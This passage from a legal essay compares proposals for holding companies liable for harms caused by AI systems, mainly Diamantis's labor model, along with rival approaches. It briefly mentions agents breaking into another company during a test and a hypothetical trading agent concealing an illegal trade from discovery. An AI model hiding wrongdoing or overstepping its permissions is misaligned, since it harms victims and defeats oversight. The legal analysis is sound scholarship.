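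A less straightforward example from Diamantis is a mortgage lender whose automated platform has a racially discriminatory effect but may also have a business justification. Suppose the platform approves 70 percent of white applicants and 55 percent of Black applicants. If loan officers had produced those figures, a court would not normally infer from the figures alone that they meant to discriminate. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a case about the hiring of veterans by the state of Massachusetts, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means acting because of the effect on a group, not merely knowing about it. Under the comparison with employees, this lender is therefore not liable for intentional discrimination.

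A prosecutor or plaintiff would have a stronger case if the platform rejected people whose files matched those of successful applicants except for signs of race. The case would be stronger still if managers had seen this and kept the platform running, but then their own knowledge might be enough to hold the company liable under ordinary respondeat superior. The extended corporate mind matters mainly when the pattern is incriminating and no person knew about it, as in the trading example.

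### Disputed philosophy and unlucky patterns

Many philosophers reject the extended mind thesis. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, for instance, argue that a tool can be closely connected to someone's thinking without becoming part of it, and that Otto merely uses his notebook. If they are right, a bank might also seem merely to use its trading program.

Diamantis has a good reply in his 2021 article, although he makes the point about companies in general. The law defines what counts as a company's mind, just as it does for a company's acts, and the definition has changed before. Courts once held that a company could not have a criminal state of mind at all. They can therefore include software in the corporate mind whether or not Otto's notebook is part of his. This reply saves the proposal, but it makes the philosophy mostly an illustration. The reasons for the change then have to be practical,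 such as deterring harm and treating software and staff alike.

The other objection is that a pattern may be an accident. A trading program that buys shares just before a bid may have used a secret file, or it may have detected a signal in public prices. With enough programs, some will produce suspicious patterns by chance. Suppose a bank runs 200 independent trading strategies, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of producing a run of trades that looks like insider trading. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. A prosecutor who picked out that strategy afterwards and showed its trades to a jury would have a persuasive case against an innocent bank.

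Courts also have to infer people's intentions from conduct, and they do so by looking at more than the result. In the trading example, they would want to know whether the program had opened the file. An expert could also run the program again without the file to see whether it still buys, which is impossible with a human trader. But this test requires the model and its inputs, and the court depends on the bank to have kept them.

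A single accident is even weaker evidence. Diamantis told Corporate Crime Reporter that the prosecutor in the Uber case reportedly declined to charge the company because no individual employee had the mental state that manslaughter requires. His 2020 rule probably would not have changed this. A human driver who once failed to recognize a pedestrian would look careless, but a court would need more evidence, such as a series of near misses that the company ignored, to call the driver or the company reckless.

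The comparison also becomes less certain as software does things that people cannot. No firm has had 700 employees who met on a secret message board and broke into another company during the same test. A court could ask what it would infer about a firm that had such employees, but it would have no experience of them to draw on.

### Measuring what a company knows

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes that a company's knowledge of a fact depends on how easily it can find the fact and how reliable the answer would be. This limits what a company counts as knowing. If it knew everything on its servers, it would know the contents of millions of forgotten emails.

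The calculation starts with each procedure the company could use, such as an AI search of its files or a manual review. Each has an expected cost T, for example in hours, and a total error rate ε, which combines the chances of retrieving the wrong material, of the AI making something up and of a faulty check:

$$\varepsilon = 1-(1-\varepsilon_{\text{retrieval}})(1-\varepsilon_{\text{generation}})(1-\varepsilon_{\text{verification}})$$

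This formula assumes that the three kinds of error are independent. Where they are not, Perrier would measure the joint error directly. The procedure's score is then

$$s = \frac{1}{1+T/\tau^*}\times(1-\varepsilon)$$

where τ* is a reference time that suits the context. A procedure that takes exactly the reference time can score at most one half. The company's score for the fact is that of its best procedure, and the company counts as knowing the fact if the score reaches a threshold, which depends on the stakes and the legal standard.

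The bank example can be scored with invented numbers. An AI search would find the bid plans in six minutes, with error rates of 5, 4 and 1 percent. If the reference time is one hour, this search scores about 0.82. A manual review that takes 100 hours scores about 0.01, even if it is almost free of error. The bank therefore gets 0.82, and it knows about the bid if the threshold is 0.8 but not if it is 0.9. If the reference time is 15 minutes, the AI search scores about 0.64 and the bank does not know at either threshold.

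The formula makes the dispute more precise but does not settle it, because someone still has to choose the reference time and the threshold. The error rates are easier to defend, because companies can estimate them by testing and American courts already consider known error rates when deciding whether to admit expert evidence.

A high score also shows only that the company could easily have found out. Lawyers often call that constructive knowledge, meaning the company should have known, but many crimes require actual knowledge. Perrier relates the measure to several legal standards, including actual and constructive knowledge, recklessness and willful blindness (deliberately avoiding the truth). A company that declined to run an easy and reliable search might count as willfully blind. But better search tools can raise a company's score and never lower it, so a company worried about liability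 has some reason not to buy them, and without them it would have no such search to decline.

The measure also applies only to knowledge. It could help a court decide whether the bank knew about the bid, but not whether a lending program turned someone down because of race, or whether two pricing programs had reached an agreement.

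## Objections, rival proposals and Diamantis's later work

Diamantis's case for the labor model rests on four assumptions: that existing law leaves a real gap, that an employer's liability for its staff is a good model for filling it, that courts should judge what the algorithm did as well as what people did, and that companies will prevent more harm if they have to pay for it. Other writers dispute each of these assumptions, though few are answering him. Brady discusses the labor model directly. Martin Petrin, a law professor at York University in Toronto, cites the Duke article in *AI accountability from the outside in* as a detailed version of a view he examines more generally. *Law-Following AI 4*, by Cullen O'Keefe (2022), cites the 2020 and 2021 articles. Most of the others propose their own rules.

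### How rare the gap is

Petrin thinks true liability gaps are possible but probably rare, because a court can usually trace the harm to something a company did badly when it designed, trained, tested, chose or supervised the system. He allows two exceptions. In one, everyone took reasonable care and an unforeseeable harm happened anyway. In the other, the offense requires intent or knowledge that no person or company had, and the victim cannot sue for negligence instead. In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Herbosch reaches a similar view through economic analysis and criticizes scholars who assume AI is uniquely disruptive.

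Petrin's exceptions are the cases Diamantis cares about most, so the two disagree mainly about how common those cases are. Counting lawsuits would not settle the question, because victims who expect to lose seldom sue.

Victims would also have to prove more under Petrin's proposal than under respondeat superior. When a delivery firm's driver runs a red light and injures a cyclist, respondeat superior makes the firm pay even if it was careful. If software was driving, Petrin's proposal would require the cyclist to prove a mistake in its training or testing. That is harder even when there was a mistake, because the firm holds the evidence and outsiders may not be able to interpret it. Petrin acknowledges these problems of proof.

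Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would reduce them by extending negligence. Courts would let people recover for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. They would also apply the "malfunction doctrine" from products liability, which lets a court infer a defect from the way a product failed, even if nobody can identify it. The cyclist could then point to the red light as evidence of carelessness. This might help as many victims as the labor model would, but a firm could presumably still defend itself by proving that it had been careful, a defense an employer doesn't have when its driver was negligent.

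### Huberman's argument from corrective justice

Huberman reaches a conclusion close to Diamantis's but argues from corrective justice, not from prevention or shared benefit. In corrective justice, a person who wrongfully causes a loss has a duty to repair it. On this view, there must be a link between the particular company and the particular victim; it isn't enough that making the company pay would prevent accidents, or that the company can afford it.

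Negligence does not provide that link when a company carefully deploys a machine that later does something unpredictable, because the machine, not the company, performed the task. Huberman finds the link in enterprise risk, which Canadian courts use to decide when employers are liable for employees' wrongs. In *Bazley v. Curry* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held a children's care home liable for an employee's sexual assaults because his job had given him a parent's intimate authority over the children. In a companion case, it did not hold a recreational club liable for assaults by its program director, who had met children in public group activities and lured them to his home. An employer helps produce a wrong when the job significantly increases the risk of it. Huberman argues that a company that deploys a machine likewise helps produce the errors characteristic of the machine's task.

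This would make machines "pure legal agents". Their acts would create liability for the deployer, but they would have no rights, duties or money of their own. An employer can in principle recover what it paid from the employee at fault, but a deployer could recover nothing from the machine.

Vicarious liability also requires that the employee did something wrong. If every harm caused by a machine counted as a wrong, deployers would face what Huberman calls absolute liability, so courts need a way to tell wrongful harm from accident. Huberman would ask what a reasonable person would have done. A self-driving car that misses a stop sign and hits a pedestrian is negligent only if a reasonable driver would have noticed the sign. The court can judge the driving without examining the code. It treats the car as if it had goals and beliefs, as a chess player does when guessing a computer's next move.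 It doesn't have to decide whether the car really has any.

The legal scholar David Vladeck warned in 2014 that a machine might stop being anyone's agent once it decides for itself what to do. Huberman replies that employers are already liable for acts they forbade, provided the acts belong to the risks of the job. But he interprets those risks rather narrowly. In his example, a car programmed to experiment with energy efficiency starts its engine in a garage to recharge its battery, and the exhaust kills a passenger. Huberman thinks this may fall outside the risks of driving. A chauffeur who ran the engine in a closed garage to charge the battery would probably be acting within the scope of employment, so the car's victim could have a weaker claim than the chauffeur's victim would.

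Huberman sees arguments for treating either the user or the distributor as the deployer. Glavaničová and Pascucci (2022), in *Vicarious liability*, focus on design defects and would hold manufacturers liable. Diamantis's test is vague, but it has the advantage that a court would know what to look for in each company and could hold more than one of them liable.

### Strict liability and common enterprise

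Anat Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) accepts the comparison with employment but uses it to justify strict liability for AI accidents, meaning liability without proof of fault. The comparison does not fully support strict liability, because an employer is liable only if the employee has done something wrong.

For medical AI, Benny Chan proposed in 2021 that the law treat the physician, the hospital and the manufacturer as a common enterprise and make them strictly liable together. A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis would not have to show which of them made the mistake. This answers one of Diamantis's objections to strict liability, that courts would still have to decide whose algorithm it was. But a physician who could neither inspect nor change the system might have to share the cost, an outcome Diamantis's control condition is meant to prevent.

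Diamantis also objects that strict liability slows innovation. In an invented example of how that could happen, a delivery firm's drivers have ten accidents a year, each costing the victims $50,000. The drivers are at fault in four, so the firm pays $200,000. Software that had seven accidents would be safer, but under strict liability the firm would pay $350,000 and might keep its drivers. If victims could never recover for the software's accidents, the firm would pay nothing and might automate even if accidents rose to fifteen. Under the labor model, the firm would pay when the software drove worse than a reasonable driver, as it does for its human drivers.

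The labor model therefore comes closest to the principle that Phillip Morgan (2024), in *Tort Law and AI*, calls "tech-impartial". Morgan holds that tort law should neither encourage nor discourage a new technology that is as risky as existing ways of working, and that victims should not lose rights when it replaces them. Strict liability is easier to defend for unusually dangerous uses. Petrin would allow it in some narrow areas but opposes a general rule, because the risks of AI vary so much between uses.

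### Looking for fault in people or in the firm

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) want courts to trace an AI system's behavior back to human choices. In their example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates several more agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user's request was innocent.

Mukherjee and Chang would have the court examine three features of the system. Its objective would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safeguards for the care a person should take. The court would then map how the developer, any company that adapted the model, the deployer, the user and the AI systems affected one another, and divide responsibility among the people and companies. If the logs showed that the system had predicted the infringement and that the deployer had removed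 a filter that would have stopped it, the deployer would bear much of the blame. Good safeguards could also help a defendant.

Mukherjee and Chang's method uses the system's behavior as evidence that somebody was at fault, while Diamantis's labor model uses it in place of that fault. If everyone really was careful, a court following Mukherjee and Chang would have nobody to blame, and the victim would bear the loss. Diamantis can defend liability without fault by replying that companies already pay when a carefully chosen employee does wrong. That reply is more persuasive for damages than for criminal convictions, which condemn a company for a state of mind that perhaps nobody in it had.

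Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the same difficulty. Current AI agents do not have intentions as humans do, so if liability depends on intent, people could escape it by using AI agents. Ayres and Balkin would apply objective standards of conduct to the people and companies behind the software. Diamantis's 2020 article keeps the intent requirement and infers the company's intent from a pattern of behavior. An objective standard is simpler, but it does not distinguish deliberate wrongdoing from carelessness, and criminal law often punishes the two very differently.

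Brady and Petrin would judge the firm as a whole. Brady treats AI as part of the "corporate collective", shaped by the firm's culture, and would take the method of combining what different employees know and extend it to software. Brady presents this as an alternative to Diamantis's approach, but it closely resembles Diamantis's 2020 proposal that software can be part of a company's mind. Few courts have accepted combining knowledge in this way even for employees.

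Petrin would ask whether the enterprise met an objective standard of care. He finds that courts already do something like this, looking at a company's design choices, control over the system and risk management rather than at whether the AI itself acted wrongfully. This approach does not need the fiction that software is an employee. But it still depends on the company's fault, so it does not cover Petrin's own first exception, in which a careful company's software does unforeseeable harm.

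Petrin also considers the company's directors and officers, whom shareholders may sue if its AI proves expensive. He compares a manager's use of AI to reliance on an expert. Managers should choose the system with reasonable care, use it only for questions within its competence, and examine its answers critically. In the long run, though, he expects AI to make managers' personal fault less important and liability to fall on the company itself. Mukherjee and Chang want the law to move in the opposite direction.

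### AI that obeys the law itself

O'Keefe, who was then at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity, doubts that liability would restrain a capable AI agent. Vicarious liability deters the agent only through the cost to its principal, the person or company it works for. An agent acting in its principal's interest will take that cost into account, but it can reduce it by hiding what it did.

Suppose a trading agent could earn its company $200,000 from an illegal trade that would cost the company $1 million if discovered. If the agent can cut the chance of discovery to 10 percent by hiding the trade, the expected cost is $100,000 and the trade is worth making. An agent that simply had to obey the law would not make the trade, because it would be illegal even if hidden.

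O'Keefe adds that scholars still dispute whether vicarious liability applies to AI at all. Even if it does, an AI agent would be under less pressure than a human employee, who can also be personally liable. His main objection is that an agent must already be able to judge whether an act is illegal in order to estimate its principal's liability, so it would be simpler to build the agent to avoid illegal acts directly.

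O'Keefe developed the proposal with Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter in the *Fordham Law Review* in 2025. They argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should refuse to break the law even when their principals tell them to. The law would place duties on the agents themselves. Diamantis had worried that giving algorithms legal duties would lead to giving them legal rights, but O'Keefe and his co-authors think the law can impose duties without granting rights.

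O'Keefe's argument is strong as a point about how an agent should reason, but it does not address what happens when the design fails. Isolation failed with the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Training an agent to obey the law could fail too, and the people it harmed would still need someone to compensate them. Companies also need a reason to build law-abiding agents when less law-abiding ones would earn more. Liability gives them one, and regulation could too. O'Keefe accepts that further work on vicarious liability may be useful, though he expects such liability to be either ineffective or inferior to directly requiring agents to obey the law.

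### What Diamantis asks of a liability rule

In *Vicarious Liability for AI*, Diamantis sets three criteria for any rule that makes third parties liable for algorithms. It should produce good outcomes, which for him include efficient incentives for those who develop or deploy algorithms and just results for victims. It should also have a realistic chance of adoption and promote good programming values, such as making algorithms explainable. He concludes that most available models fail, but that their failures help show what a better one would look like.

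Diamantis more likely saw the labor model as the better alternative he was looking for than as one of the failures, even though the essay came out after the Duke article. According to his CV, he presented the essay in April 2021, before he gave talks called "Bots for Hire" that June and "Algorithms as Employees" that September.

Diamantis's proposal does fairly well by his own criteria. Judges could adopt it by extending a doctrine they already use, although Petrin sees no sign that courts or legislatures are inclined to treat AI as an agent. The proposal does less for explainability. A company that pays for its software's mistakes has some reason to understand them, but it gains nothing by choosing an explainable system over an equally safe one that nobody understands.

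### Reasonable AI

The labor model also needs a standard for deciding when an algorithm has been negligent. In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) proposes that courts judge the algorithm's own record rather than the care its programmers took. An algorithm would be negligent if it caused injury more often than humans and AI, taken together, do in the same kind of activity.

He rejects a comparison with humans alone because AI can and should outperform people at many tasks. He rejects a comparison with AI alone because there are often too few similar systems. For driving, suppose humans cause $h$ accidents per million miles over $H$ million miles, and AI systems together cause $a$ per million over $A$ million. The benchmark is

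$$b=\frac{hH+aA}{H+A}$$

If humans drive 90 million miles and cause 4 accidents per million miles, while AI systems drive 10 million and cause 2 per million, the benchmark is 3.8. If the shares of driving are later reversed, it falls to 2.2. A system that causes 3 accidents per million miles passes at first and fails later, so companies have to keep improving their systems.

The formula gives odd results when there is only one AI system. If that system shares the road with human drivers, its rate exceeds the benchmark exactly when it exceeds the human rate, so the standard is no stricter than the human comparison Diamantis rejects. If it took over all the driving, its rate would be the benchmark and it could never be negligent. Diamantis says the standard encourages companies to release all the algorithms that make us safer overall, and only those. Whether it does depends on whose driving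 a new system replaces. With a benchmark of 3.8, a system with a rate of 3.9 would be negligent even if it made the roads safer by replacing only human drivers with a rate of 4.

Rare harms are difficult to measure this way. American roads see roughly one death per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, the expected number of deaths for a new fleet that has driven five million miles is 0.05, so a record without deaths is weak evidence that the fleet is safe. Other harms may have no usable rate. Police record car crashes, but nobody keeps a comparable count of how often human managers discriminate when they hire.

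The standard also changes who can recover damages. In *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, a June 2024 interview, Corporate Crime Reporter asked Diamantis about a self-driving car that malfunctions and kills someone. He confirmed that the company would not be liable if the software caused fewer accidents than the baseline. Under Huberman's test, the family could recover if a reasonable driver would have avoided that crash. Similarly, an employer is liable when its human driver negligently runs a red light, even if that driver has an excellent record.

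Diamantis argues that liability should encourage companies to release software that reduces accidents, and that a company with safer software has already done so. But in 2020 he had called it unjust to leave losses with the few people injured by a useful technology. Under the 2025 standard, people injured by better-than-average software would bear those losses.

*Reasonable AI* can complete the labor model in negligence cases. A court would use control and benefit to decide which company employed the algorithm, and the accident rate to decide whether the algorithm had been negligent. It cannot replace the labor model, because a court still needs a way to connect the algorithm to a company, and an accident rate cannot show intent or knowledge. The two also do not fit together perfectly, because the 2023 article treats software like an employee and the 2025 standard can treat it differently.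 Under that standard, software can be found not negligent for a mistake that would make a human employee negligent, or found negligent even if it drives as well as the average person.

Diamantis also seems to have changed his mind about who should reform the law. In 2021 he preferred to have judges modestly extend existing doctrine. In the 2024 interview he expected his negligence standard to come through legislation, probably in the states, which already collect much of the accident data it would need.
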